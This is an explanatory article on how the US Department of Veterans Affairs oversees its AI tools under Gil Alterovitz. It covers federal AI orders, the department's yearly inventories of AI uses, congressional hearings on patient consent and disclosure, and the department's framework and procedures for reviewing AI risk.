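# Gil Alterovitz on AI oversight, use case inventories and governance at the VA

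## Alterovitz's role at the VA and the federal rules on government AI

Gil Alterovitz is a researcher in biomedical informatics, the use of computing to analyze medical and biological data. In July 2019 he became the first director of artificial intelligence at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans. He later directed its National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII). By January 2024 he was also Chief AI Officer of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of the VA that runs its hospitals and clinics. He led the work on the department's first AI strategy, and in 2024 he answered questions from Congress about how the department oversees AI.

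AI oversight at the VA is mostly administrative work. The department has to know which AI tools it runs, check them before they affect a patient's care, and hold an official accountable for the results. Federal rules set out much of this work, and they changed several times while Alterovitz held his posts.

### Career and appointment

Alterovitz has a doctorate in electrical and biomedical engineering from MIT, according to the AI Health Conference (2024), where he spoke. He came to the VA from Harvard Medical School and the Computational Health Informatics Program at Boston Children's Hospital. His earlier work often involved genomics. According to ExecutiveGov's *Harvard Medical School Professor Gil Alterovitz Named VA's First AI Director*, he served on the Obama administration's Precision Medicine Task Force and co-chaired the clinical genomics group at HL7 International, which sets standards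 for exchanging health data.

Alterovitz entered government through the Presidential Innovation Fellowship, which brings experts from industry and academia into federal agencies. Nextgov's *VA Appoints First-Ever Artificial Intelligence Director* (2019) dates his fellowship to 2017. In October 2018, as a fellow, he led a "tech sprint" at the Department of Health and Human Services, which MeriTalk's *VA Names Gil Alterovitz Department's First AI Director* describes as an effort to build apps and digital tools on open government data. He was also a core author of the White House's 2019 plan for AI research and development, according to Government Executive's *Gil Alterovitz, PhD, FACMI, FAMIA*.

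Becker's Hospital Review's *VA appoints 1st director of AI, plans to expand AI research* reported that the VA announced Alterovitz's appointment on July 10, 2019, and placed the job in its Office of Research and Development. The job's main purpose was to get more medical insight from the department's data on some 9 million veterans. Alterovitz told the VA's own writers that AI was "really the only way to move forward" on cutting costs and improving care.

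AI had spread through the VA before anyone had the job of keeping track of it. GovForum's *VA appoints Dr. Gil Alterovitz as inaugural artificial intelligence (AI) Director* quotes the department's announcement, which mentioned AI that helped to shorten waits for appointments, IBM's Watson system for interpreting cancer lab results, and REACH VET, a program that scans medical records for signs that a veteran is at high risk of suicide. Nextgov reported that one of Alterovitz's first tasks was to take stock of the AI projects already under way in different parts of the department.

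### The National Artificial Intelligence Institute

The VA set up the NAII later in 2019, with Alterovitz as director. A VA news release described it as a joint initiative of the Office of Research and Development and the Secretary's Center for Strategic Partnerships. The institute would design and carry out large AI projects and contribute to national strategy. The word "National" in its name caused some confusion in Congress. In 2024, Representative Keith Self of Texas asked whether the institute had jurisdiction over AI development nationwide, and Alterovitz replied that it was simply the institute within the VA.

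In an interview published as FedHealthIT's *A Look at the new National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII)*, Alterovitz said one practical reason for founding the institute was that outside companies wanted to build AI for veterans' health but had trouble getting the data. The usual route was a cooperative research agreement, which took so long to negotiate that few companies tried. The institute addressed this with the AI Tech Sprint, modeled on his earlier work as a fellow. VA staff pick out a small data set that the department can share safely, and several outside teams build tools on it at the same time. A tool that works can then move on to a larger data set. Alterovitz called this a "wider entry funnel."

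A department that takes in more AI tools also has more to check. Neither the release nor the interview mentions a power to approve or stop AI projects, although the institute's research topics included trustworthy AI and explainable AI (systems that can give reasons for their recommendations). Policy work became more prominent later. By July 2023, slides that Alterovitz (2023) presented to a federal advisory committee on health statistics listed the institute's field as "research, implementation, policy and collaboration" and included a framework of six principles for judging AI. The institute was now both promoting AI and helping to review it, which makes independent review harder to arrange. This is not necessarily a fault, since the people who understood the technology worked there.

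### A large health system with three levels of decision

The fullest public account of how this worked comes from a House subcommittee hearing on January 29, 2024. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs published the transcript as *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025). Alterovitz testified alongside Charles Worthington, the VA's Chief Technology Officer and department-wide Chief AI Officer. The two men had different jobs, but their testimony is easy to confuse.

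According to Worthington's written statement, the VA has more than 9 million patients, over 120,000 clinicians and about 1,200 medical facilities, and it holds more than 1,100 petabytes of sensitive information, including 10 billion medical images. AI can enter this system in many ways. A researcher may build a model, a sprint may produce one, or a hospital may buy a device that already contains AI. Worthington gave the example of GI Genius, a commercial product that helps doctors spot polyps during a colonoscopy. Alterovitz said the institute had 15 to 20 projects of its own, of which "maybe like three" were in use across the network. Much of the AI that patients encountered therefore came from outside the institute.

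The subcommittee's chairman, Representative Matthew Rosendale of Montana, asked who vets proposed AI projects and decides what the VA will approve. Worthington replied that the VA was in the early stages of governing AI as a separate category, and that AI uses had so far gone up to the department's Data Governance Council. Alterovitz then added that there were "multiple layers":

- At the level of the medical center, four centers were piloting an AI oversight committee, a local body that reviews AI entering the hospital outside research, for example through purchasing.
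- The next level up is the Veterans Integrated Services Network (VISN), a regional group of medical centers. Alterovitz said only that there was "other work" there.
- At the national level, an AI Working Group sat within the department's data governance structure. New federal rules were about to move that responsibility to more senior officials.

Alterovitz explained the layers as a way to sort projects by risk, because a central office could not examine every project closely. This design seems right. A national committee should spend less time on a small local pilot than on a tool that scores every patient in the country for suicide risk.

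Triage depends on the lower levels existing, but in January 2024 they barely did. There were four committees for 1,200 facilities, although many of those are clinics that would never need their own. Rosendale worried that if each level decided for itself, two hospitals might reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Worthington agreed that the central level had to ensure consistency, and said that local staff could then decide on smaller pilots and early-stage projects. He also pointed out that any system that goes into live use and handles veterans' data already needs an "authority to operate," a formal sign-off that applies with or without AI. But his written statement describes that sign-off as based on a system's security and privacy, so a model could pass and still give poor medical predictions.

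### The federal orders and memoranda

The VA based its AI rules on existing federal policy. Two presidents issued executive orders on AI in government, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies how to carry out such orders, added detailed instructions.

Executive Order 13960, which President Donald Trump issued in December 2020, required civilian agencies to follow nine principles when building, buying or using AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored (Federal Register, 2020). Each agency also had to compile a yearly inventory of its AI use cases, or the specific tasks to which it applied AI, and publish it as far as was legal and practical. If an existing use conflicted with the order, the agency had to draw up a plan to fix or retire it, but only had to "strive" to carry out the plan within 180 days, subject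 to its resources. The order did not cover AI research and development, the NAII's main work, though it asked that the principles inform research aimed at future government use.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Its main practical effect on agencies was to require each one to name a Chief AI Officer, with primary responsibility for coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks.

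In March 2024, OMB gave agencies instructions for carrying out that order in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually known by its number, M-24-10. Agencies had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, and large agencies also had to convene a governance body of senior officials in that time. The memorandum classified AI as safety-impacting or rights-impacting if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action affecting people's safety or rights. Agencies had to adopt minimum practices for these systems by December 1, 2024, or stop using them. The practices included a written impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, continued monitoring after launch, and an evaluation by someone not directly involved in developing the system. An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year, and its Chief AI Officer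 could waive a requirement for a particular system by giving reasons in writing.

M-24-10 also narrowed the research exemption. Basic and applied research remained exempt unless its purpose was to develop particular AI applications within the agency. Much of the NAII's work had that purpose. A sprint project meant for VA hospitals, for example, was no longer exempt simply because it was research.

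Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). In April, the Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-10 with Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

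The rules changed less than the politics might suggest. Agencies still had to have a Chief AI Officer, a governance board and a yearly public inventory. The two risk categories became one, high-impact AI, but the test was still whether the output is a principal basis for a consequential decision. Agencies had a year to document their minimum practices for such AI and had to stop using any system that did not comply. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found some elements similar to the earlier guidance but said the new model was more flexible and left more to the agencies.

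Two of the 2025 rule's looser provisions matter for a system like the VA's. Officials at the "lowest appropriate level" may now accept the risk of an AI use, which moves decisions away from headquarters. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the practices where they can. Alterovitz had told Congress that the institute's tools typically began as pilots in up to about four medical centers. Under the 2025 rule, a tool could reach real patients with the fewest mandatory checks during this pilot stage.

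The inventory survived the change of government partly because it no longer depended on an executive order. Congress had required it in the Advancing American AI Act, which the 2025 memorandum cites. Representative Self had complained at the January 2024 hearing that he heard a lot about executive orders and little about law, but the inventory, at least, was required by law.

Alterovitz's public statements on oversight date mainly from 2021 to 2024, within the period of the first two orders. At the time of the January 2024 hearing, OMB had published a draft of M-24-10 but not the final version, and the VA witnesses described a governance board that they were still setting up. Alterovitz accompanied Worthington to another House hearing on February 15, 2024, also before the final memorandum, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2024). By September 15, 2025, when Worthington testified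 under the new rules, Evan Carey was the institute's acting director, according to the witness list of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025).

### The 2021 AI strategy

Between the first order and the second, the VA wrote its own AI strategy. FedScoop's *Dr. Gil Alterovitz* credits him with bringing together more than 20 VA offices to produce it, and his 2023 slides describe the VA as one of the first five federal agencies to have one. The VA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021) has four goals: use existing AI to improve veterans' outcomes and experiences, build the department's AI capacity, increase trust in AI among veterans and others, and expand partnerships with other agencies and industry.

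The strategy covers oversight under its first and third goals. It calls for a department-wide catalog of AI, standards to evaluate every AI product, and continued monitoring of performance and bias against the nine principles of the 2020 order. It also proposes a certification procedure to ensure that developers train AI on data representative of the people the VA serves. It describes the "decentralized network of local VA facilities" as an advantage because it links researchers and users across the country. Three years later, Rosendale was worried about that decentralization.

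In a Department of Veterans Affairs news release, Alterovitz described the aim as "creating a balance between innovation, safety and trust." He said the department would pursue it by training leaders, practitioners and relevant users to keep AI work ethical, legal and up to standard. Training is useful, but it is a fairly weak form of oversight because it relies on the people who want to use a tool to notice what is wrong with it. The strategy's other measures were stronger in principle. It proposed to track progress by, for example, the percentage of AI tools that met the certification criteria and the percentage of employees who completed ethics training, but it set no target for either. It left execution to a steering group that did not yet exist. Worthington's remark in 2024 that the VA was still in the early stages of AI governance suggests that much of this took longer than hoped.

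The department updated the strategy in October 2025. GovCIO Media's *2025 Marks the Year of Tech Talent Reinvention at VA* quotes the new version, which describes a "dual-track approach" in which early experiments go ahead and their lessons shape later standards. ExecutiveGov reported that the strategy gives the central roles to the NAII and the Office of the Chief AI Officer, while local teams adapt AI to their own work. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that in 2025 the two offices had coordinated the department's health care AI "without a formalized governance relationship."

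## The list of AI uses and what it told Congress and patients

VA officials used the yearly AI use case inventory mainly to find out what AI the department had. In January 2024, Alterovitz told Congress that the inventory was how patients could learn about the AI tools in everyday use at VA hospitals. The inventory worked moderately well as a management record but badly as a way to inform patients.

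### From catalog to public list

Alterovitz described the start of this work at a 2021 event covered in FedScoop's *Agencies sharing AI use cases after December executive order*. The NAII was compiling a catalog of AI use cases with the department's Data Governance Council, its Veteran Engagement Board and other federal agencies. He stressed the practical benefit, saying the executive order had "really enabled agencies to learn from each other."

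The Department of Veterans Affairs published the list on its research office's web page. In July 2024 the page had nearly 130 entries, each with only a name and a summary. The summaries read like answers to a staff survey, and a few mention a survey. A researcher on a depression drug trial wrote that the NAII's chief of staff had advised filling out the survey as well as possible, and that the dates entered were "100% incorrect" because there was no way to enter them properly.

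Staff seem to have reported anything that might count as AI. The list included virtual reality goggles for recreation therapy and software that downloads incoming faxes. One team wrote that it was "NOT using artificial intelligence, per se," and another wrote that its project had not started. GI Genius, the polyp detector that Worthington mentioned to Congress, appeared five times, apparently because different sites reported it separately. One of the five entries came from staff who were still trying to buy the device.

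So an entry could be a device in daily use, a study of old records or just a plan, which affects every total the VA has given since. Even a messy list has some value, because a central office cannot review a tool it doesn't know about. But the VA's list also fell short of the federal instructions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them, including the VA, update theirs to include required information. According to the GAO director Carol Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, the VA's inventory left out some of the information OMB had requested and gave other items incorrectly. The VA had still not carried out the recommendation in September 2025.

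### The dispute over 128, 300 and 21

Representative Self brought up the number of AI use cases twice at the hearing on January 29, 2024. In his first round of questions, he asked Alterovitz how many were under way, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs transcript. When Alterovitz asked whether he meant the institute or the whole VA, Self said the institute. Alterovitz said it had 15 to 20 projects, with about three in wide use.

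In the second round, Self compared that answer with figures for the whole department. He said the VA had given the House a list of 128 use cases for this hearing and the Senate a list of 300, and had put 21 in advanced implementation. He asked why the numbers differed.

Worthington replied that the inventory was "a work in progress for us." He said the VA had compiled it at different times to comply with different OMB memos, and it had grown. He was not familiar with what the VA had told each chamber. Alterovitz offered to clarify "what these numbers could be," but Self cut him off: "I do not want a speculation, doctor." Self complained that Congress got answers like this fairly often and told the witnesses to make sure they knew who was in charge.

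This complaint was partly mistaken, because the number of the institute's own projects was never supposed to match the count for the whole department. Alterovitz had asked which of the two Self wanted, and he may well have been about to make that distinction again.

The gap between 128 and 300 is harder to excuse, and Worthington's explanation does not fit it well. If the VA supplied the list of 128 for this hearing, 128 was probably the more recent number, so growth would not explain the gap. The published page had about as many entries as the House list, which suggests that the 128 were the public inventory. Nobody at the hearing said what the 300 were.

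### How the VA collected the 2024 inventory

The VA collected its next list more systematically. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) replaced the earlier instructions, told agencies to use a definition of AI from federal law, and covered both the AI they used and how they managed its risks.

*Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Worthington, 2024) describes how the department compiled its list of AI uses. The department sent all its offices a memorandum with a link to a form for anyone responsible for an AI use case. Leaders of its new AI Governance Council then followed up with the offices under them. Staff also asked everyone who had reported a use case in 2022 or 2023 for an update.

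All of this depended on people answering, so the plan's more useful idea was to look for AI in approval processes that the VA already had, including the authority to operate and requests for new software. An office that ignored the memorandum would still need approval to run its system, and the Chief AI Officer's staff could find the unreported use case there. In September 2024 the department had only "begun" these checks. They could also miss AI added in an update to a product the VA already owned, and Worthington had told Congress in February that vendors were gradually adding AI features to existing products.

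In *Pioneering the Future*, VA staff members Colón Vargas and Mathur (2024) describe the daily work: digital forms, automated data pipelines, a support email address and regular office hours for questions. Their post is mostly cheerful, but they mention tight deadlines and changing requirements and ask policymakers for earlier guidance.

The list's coverage changed too. The older list included many research studies, but Worthington's plan treated most AI research as outside the 2024 rules, so the totals for 2023 and 2024 are not fully comparable.

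### What the totals count

| Inventory | Total use cases | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 100 | 40 |
| 2024 | 227 | 130 |
| 2025 | 367 | 138 |

The 2023 figures come from Worthington's testimony on February 15, 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025). The later figures come from Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*.

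GAO and MeriTalk give a slightly different total of 229 use cases for 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) also includes the number 227, but as the count of safety-impacting or rights-impacting uses across the whole government, of which the VA had 145. Harris told Congress that the VA went from 40 use cases in 2023 to 229 in 2024. Since 40 is also Worthington's figure for AI in operation, Harris was probably comparing the tools in use in 2023 with the entire list for 2024. The number of tools in operation roughly tripled between those years.

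The 2025 total needs the most care. MeriTalk gives the full breakdown:

- 138 deployed
- 21 in a pilot stage
- 136 in "pre-deployment," meaning development or acquisition
- 72 retired, meaning that the VA had listed them in 2024 and since stopped developing or using them

Only 38 percent of the AI uses on the 2025 list were deployed. The list grew by 62 percent in a year, mostly through projects that had not yet reached general use. The number in operation rose by 6 percent, from 130 to 138, and even that increase is uncertain because the two inventories labeled active systems differently. If the VA carried over every 2024 entry that it did not retire, about 140 of the 2025 entries were new.

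Some coverage missed this. Military Times began one article by saying the VA had disclosed 367 use cases "operating across the agency," although the article later mentions that some were retired. The department's press office did not make this clearer when it described the inventory as evidence of "steady growth" and "expanding real-world impact."

The VA lists its retired tools, which is useful because readers can see what the department has dropped. One of them, MARS, was meant to sort incident tickets about the new health record system by whether they might affect patient safety. The 2024 inventory listed it as "initiated," and a year later it was retired. But, as Military Times noted, the inventory does not give reasons for retirements. Readers cannot tell whether a tool failed, duplicated another one or lost its funding.

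The count is also a poor measure of how much AI people encounter. VA GPT, the department's internal chat tool, has more than 95,000 users, according to MeriTalk, while the older list had five entries for one polyp detector. Most of the deployed or piloted uses in 2025, 107 of 159, were in health care. In September 2025, Worthington said that 82 percent of the VA's use cases came from VHA, according to MeriTalk.

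The entries have improved. For deployed high-impact systems, they now include much more than a name and a summary. They record whether the VA completed steps such as testing, an impact assessment and staff training, and whether people can appeal. Military Times found that some entries had measured results while others had only a basic description. The added detail makes the list much more useful to auditors but helps patients less.

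### Consent, model cards and the public list

Rosendale asked at the January 2024 hearing whether the VA tells veterans when it feeds their health information into an AI model, or when AI rather than a person does an analysis that affects them. Stephania Griffin, who directed VHA's privacy office, said there was no specific notice. She explained that privacy law requires the VA to tell patients how it collects, uses and shares their data, whatever the technology. She thought the department's governance bodies should look more closely at whether AI needed its own notice.

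Alterovitz gave a fuller answer later in the hearing. Patients in research studies give informed consent through an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects research participants. Outside research, the NAII was piloting model cards, which he compared to a pamphlet explaining how the AI is used. There would be one version for patients and another for doctors who wanted to know more about how the AI worked. The VA had generally publicized tools already in operation "on our website, through the inventory."

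Rosendale asked whether the VA still lacked a good, consistent disclosure process that veterans signed off on. "That is correct," Alterovitz said.

This candid answer conceded most of Rosendale's point. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page linked to the inventory from a list of guidance documents, and the link was labeled with the title of an executive order. A patient would have to know that the inventory existed, find it, recognize a product by name and then work out whether their own hospital used it, which the summaries usually don't say.

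Model cards are a better idea because somebody can hand one to the patient. But a card only informs patients, and Rosendale also wanted veterans to have a choice. Speakers at the hearing tended to treat notice and consent as the same thing. The VA could give notice of nearly all its AI fairly easily, but asking for consent each time would be far more disruptive.

### The search for suicide risk in clinical notes

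Rosendale's main example was software that searches doctors' notes for signs of suicide risk. He asked how often it produced false positives and what level of accuracy the VA would accept. He worried that a wrong result could limit a veteran's personal freedom and gun ownership. He pointed out that the notes are subjective to begin with and that veterans who knew about the software might tell their doctors less.

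If knowing about the software makes patients less open, then telling them does some harm, which could be serious in suicide prevention. But hiding the software to keep patients talking would be hard to defend, and they would trust the VA even less if they found out later.

Alterovitz agreed that these concerns needed attention. He said that a human always looks at the results and that the software helps staff get through a large amount of text. He did not give an error rate.

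The inventory entry describes a study of whether this kind of text analysis can improve the VA's existing predictions of suicide deaths. Its summary says the team was "attempting" to extract the signals and would compare them with current methods. Yet Chairman Rosendale spoke of it as a tool in use, and Alterovitz did not directly correct him. FedScoop's *House Republicans scrutinize VA for lack of AI disclosures, inadequate contractor sanctions* also reported that the department used it alongside its current methods.

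Later work supports the reading that it was research. *Computing 3-Step Theory of Suicide Factor Scores* (Meerwijk, Shotqara and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same project. The team was still working out how best to turn information from the notes into scores that separate patients who will attempt or die by suicide from those with no suicidal thoughts or attempts.

A committee chairman and a specialist reporter both mistook a study for a working tool, and most patients would probably make the same mistake. The published list had at least six other entries on suicide risk. REACH VET was in operation and several of the others were research, but the page had no column for project status, so readers had to guess it from the summaries.

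Consent is also a limited safeguard in research. Alterovitz said that where research involved a consent form, veterans "could be aware" of the AI, but some studies have no such form. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, a separate VA study of the same kind, drew on about 245,000 clinical notes. Its review board decided that informed consent was not needed because the researchers relied on existing records. That is reasonable under federal research rules, since contacting thousands of people about old notes would often be impractical. But it means that researchers can search a veteran's records for signs of suicide risk without telling the veteran.

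### The VA's reply and later changes

On February 15, 2024, Rosendale again asked Worthington and Alterovitz when the VA would put a notification and consent procedure in place. Worthington answered that VHA's ethics group was working on the approach and that there was no target date. He expected the inventory to be the basis for any disclosures, but called it "a pretty technical document" that the VA would have to make understandable to patients. Carolyn Clancy, a senior VHA official, added that the first step had been a broad ethical framework for protecting veterans' data and that her colleagues were still developing the processes and standards. Rosendale said the VA was already using AI without giving veterans a choice, which he called "dangerous" and "dishonest."

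Worthington fairly countered that much of the AI in operation came with approved medical devices, and that existing guidance on standards of care and disclosure might already cover some of them. One example is ClearRead, which helps radiologists with chest scans. Doctors do not ask permission for every piece of software in a scanner, and a separate form for each one would mostly teach patients to sign without reading. This argument is much weaker for a model that estimates a veteran's risk of suicide, or for software that listens to an appointment.

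The clearest change since then has been for software of that last kind. For one such tool, Ambient AI Scribe, the VA describes a process close to what Rosendale had asked for. The tool listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and writes the clinical note. VA Press Secretary Quinn Slaven told Military Times (*VA uses hundreds of AI systems*, 2026) that the provider asks at the start of the visit whether the veteran wants to use it and explains how it works. The veteran can opt out, or ask the provider to turn it off at any time.

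Markus Williams, a Navy veteran, said a nurse asked if he agreed to the use of the scribe and "didn't seem too happy" when he refused. Tim King, who served in the Army, said nobody had ever asked him, though this may only mean that his doctors don't use it. Jon Retzer of the Disabled American Veterans called the inventory an important step, but said veterans should be clearly notified when AI is involved in decisions about their care or benefits. He said that even when a clinician makes the final decision, the patient may learn little about how AI influenced the documentation behind it.

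Chat tools illustrate his concern. VHA allows staff to use VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat with patient health information, according to VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and clinicians can copy the output into a patient's record. A veteran could therefore refuse the scribe at the start of an appointment and still end up with a note that a chat tool helped write. The inspector general has since recommended that VHA consider whether to adapt safeguards for tools such as the scribe to chat tools, and VA OIG lists that recommendation as open.

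## How AI projects were reviewed for risk and trustworthiness

At the January 2024 hearing, Rosendale told Alterovitz that the VA had created new offices for AI but had not updated most of its policies. He then asked how Alterovitz knew a bad AI use case when he saw one, calling it a simple question.

According to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs transcript, Alterovitz said reviewers work through a series of questions about a use case and then judge whether it is consistent with the principles of the Trustworthy AI Framework, which the VA adopted in July 2023. His staff were still developing the guide to these questions. He said the VA had reviewed projects this way for "a couple years." Since the framework was six months old, the earlier reviews presumably used the nine principles of the 2020 executive order.

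Alterovitz said later in the hearing that an inconsistent project can get a "consistency plan," in which reviewers keep going back for more answers and perhaps more analysis of the data. The 2020 order had told agencies to draw up plans to fix or retire such projects, but Alterovitz spoke only of fixing them.

Rosendale also asked whether anyone had ever rejected an AI use case. Worthington said he would have to check. When Rosendale returned to the subject in February, he asked instead whether any veterans had refused AI, and Worthington knew of no examples. So neither hearing established whether VA reviewers had ever turned a project down. Reviews can still be useful without rejecting any projects if they make teams fix faults early, but the witnesses gave no examples of that either.

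### The six principles

Alterovitz and several VA colleagues explained the framework in a 2024 paper, *From theory to practice* (Makridis, Mueller et al.). Federal agencies had too many lists of AI principles to follow: nine principles in the 2020 order, five in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and seven from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The VA also had its own data ethics rules. The paper compares the wording of these and other lists and groups similar items under six headings.

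The paper also applies the six principles to an example, a language model that answers patients' health questions before they talk to a clinician. The table gives shortened versions of one or two of the paper's questions for each principle.

| VA principle | What it takes from the 2020 order | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | Purposeful and performance-driven | Did developers train the model for these inquiries, or is it a general-purpose tool? |
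| Effective and safe | Accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient | How does it compare with human patient support? How does it commonly fail? |
| Secure and private | Safe, secure and resilient; respect for privacy | How does the system store what patients type? Who has access? |
| Fair and equitable | Respect for civil rights and liberties | Does it work equally well across race, gender and income? |
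| Transparent and explainable | Understandable; transparent | Do patients know that a language model was involved? |
| Accountable and monitored | Responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; accountable | Who tracks performance? How do users document their use of it? |

The paper treats effectiveness and safety as one principle because an inaccurate diagnostic tool can directly harm a patient. It cites a model that did well in a controlled setting but failed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 67 percent of patients at a hospital. At the February hearing, David Newman-Toker, a Johns Hopkins neurologist who studies diagnosis, said the framework's principles on safety, fairness and accountability were crucial and that following them would put the VA in a better position than many other places, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs.

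What counts as a passing answer is much less clear. The first principle calls for clear benefits with "minimal risks," a phrase that Makridis and colleagues acknowledge people interpret differently. They recommend forecasting a tool's costs and benefits and comparing the tool with a non-AI alternative. They also want AI to be more accurate than current practice. Reviewers can measure these things, but two reviewers could read the same forecast and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

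In April 2024, a member of a federal advisory committee asked how health systems tell good secondary uses of patient data from bad ones. "I wish there was an answer like in this case, it works," Alterovitz replied, and said the VA has to evaluate each case individually. He was right that no single standard could fit both a polyp detector and a program that sorts faxes, but the VA could set standards for each type of tool, such as the share of sepsis cases an alarm must detect.

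### Separate routes for research and hospital care

At the same meeting of the committee that advises the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office concerned with electronic health records, Alterovitz explained that the form of review depended on how a project entered the VA. According to ONC's *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee Meeting Transcript* (2024), the VA was piloting additional AI questions for the committees that already review research. Alterovitz wanted them to ask the right questions from the beginning without having to invent a new institutional review board (IRB) process.

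This change was sensible and easy to make. Members of an IRB know a lot about consent and the risks to participants, but they may not think to ask whether a model's training data resemble the patients in the study. But an IRB's job is to protect those participants, so its approval does not show that hospitals should use the finished model.

Four medical centers were piloting AI oversight committees, which covered operational uses. In his slides for the meeting, *AI in Health Care at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA)* (2024), Alterovitz gave quality improvement and purchasing as examples of how AI enters a medical center. In quality improvement, hospital staff can build a model to improve their own service without treating it as research, so an IRB may never see it.

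The VA was also testing AI in SimVET, a simulated environment with versions of VistA, the VA's older medical records system, and the Cerner system that is replacing it. Alterovitz compared this to a small "AI assurance lab," a place to check a model before hospitals rely on it. Clancy had told the House in February that VHA would test dictation tools at its simulation center in Orlando so staff could work out how to fit them into their routines.

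Simulation lets staff find problems without risk to a patient. It is particularly useful for checking whether a tool works with both records systems, which Worthington had said would take a lot of testing. It is less useful for predicting how a tool will perform on real wards. Peter Embí of Vanderbilt University Medical Center told the ONC committee that a predictive algorithm might perform differently if a hospital moved it from one floor to another. Hospitals therefore need to keep checking tools after launch.

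### CuraPatient and the local committees

The most detailed public example of an oversight committee's role comes from CuraPatient, a company that needed the committee's approval. Its co-founder, Charles Rockefeller, testified at the February 2024 hearing. CuraPatient makes software to support patients and medical staff, and it had won the VA's first AI Tech Sprint. It was working with VA medical centers in Long Beach, California, and Washington, D.C., beginning with patients who had long COVID.

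Rockefeller said both centers had AI oversight committees and policies, and that his system could move forward only with their full approval. He said the work followed the 2020 executive order, NIST's risk framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The company had spent more than two years on a separate federal security certification, which involved 421 security controls.

This is the vendor's account, and Rockefeller used the same testimony to ask Congress for faster contracting and more funding. It is still evidence that the committees existed and that at least one company expected to need their permission. But Rockefeller did not describe a decision by either committee or any change its members requested.

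He also said of the system that "the more it is used, the smarter it becomes." If he meant that the model keeps learning from patients, it would change after the committee approved it, so the committee would need to set limits on those changes or review the system again.

Local review also raised Rosendale's question about consistency between hospitals. Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, who chaired the February hearing, said her subcommittee had heard that regional networks (VISNs) were pursuing their own AI projects and sometimes duplicating VHA's work. The witnesses did not compare decisions by different committees, so their testimony cannot show whether those decisions were consistent, though with only four pilots there may have been little to compare.

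### The three-step review of September 2024

By September 2024 the VA had a more formal national process. Worthington set it out in the compliance plan he wrote for OMB:

1. The person responsible for a use case submits a short intake form. Reviewers decide whether it is AI and whether the 2024 federal rules cover it. Research that is not part of operations usually drops out here.
2. If the rules do cover it, that person answers a longer questionnaire that OMB requires. Reviewers use the answers to decide whether the AI is safety-impacting or rights-impacting. If it is neither, the review ends.
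3. For safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI, there is a further questionnaire. Reviewers then decide whether the project meets the federal minimum practices, such as realistic testing and continued monitoring. A new tool has to meet them before it goes into operation, unless it gets an extension or a waiver.

In the second step, reviewers decide only whether a project could seriously affect someone's safety or rights. This is narrower than the consistency test, because they do not have to judge whether the project is trustworthy in general. The VA wrote a document that classifies a range of possible uses and gives a reason for each classification, so reviewers in different regions can compare a new project with the same examples. They would also get training from the Chief AI Officer's staff or the NAII. The document and the training were the VA's best answer to Rosendale's worry about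 consistency.

The third step was less developed. Worthington wrote that the rubric for reviewing use cases was "currently in development," less than three months before the December 1 deadline for existing tools to comply. In the first year, reviewers would mostly read the evidence and make a qualitative judgment, weighing the whole system against the non-AI alternative. That is reasonable for a new process, but it relies heavily on each reviewer's judgment.

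Several VISNs had set up or were setting up their own AI oversight subcommittees, and the NAII was planning to have VISN representatives review projects in their own regions. Local reviewers know how a hospital works, which helps them spot practical problems, but they may also find it harder to reject colleagues' projects.

### An illustration: predicting the results of surgery

In January 2024, Rosendale raised a difficult example with Alterovitz, a VA project that applied machine learning to patients' genetic information and physical traits to predict and improve surgical results. He asked what the surgeon's responsibility was if the AI advised against an operation because of a veteran's genes.

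Alterovitz talked about what reviewers would need to know, including whether different genetic variants mattered for different groups of patients and how to measure surgical results in different settings. He said research projects allow more time for such questions. He did not say what the surgeon should do.

The September 2024 process did not exist yet, so the following hypothetical example shows how it could apply to a project like this one.

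If researchers first train the model on old records and no surgeon sees its predictions, reviewers would probably find it out of scope at step one. An IRB would review the study instead, perhaps with the added AI questions.

If the researchers then began a study in which surgeons saw the predictions before deciding whether to operate, the project should return to step one, this time in scope. Worthington's plan applies both the research rules and the 2024 AI rules to forward-looking studies with real-world impact. At step two, reviewers would very likely call the project safety-impacting, because a wrong prediction could lead to a harmful operation or prevent a necessary one. Step three would then require evidence that the model works in realistic conditions. That evidence should include separate results for groups such as women, who are a minority of veterans and may be poorly represented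 in the data.

The process is weakest where a project has to return to step one, because somebody has to notice that the research has started to influence care and then submit a new form. The researchers are best placed to notice, but they also have the most to lose if a new review delays their project.

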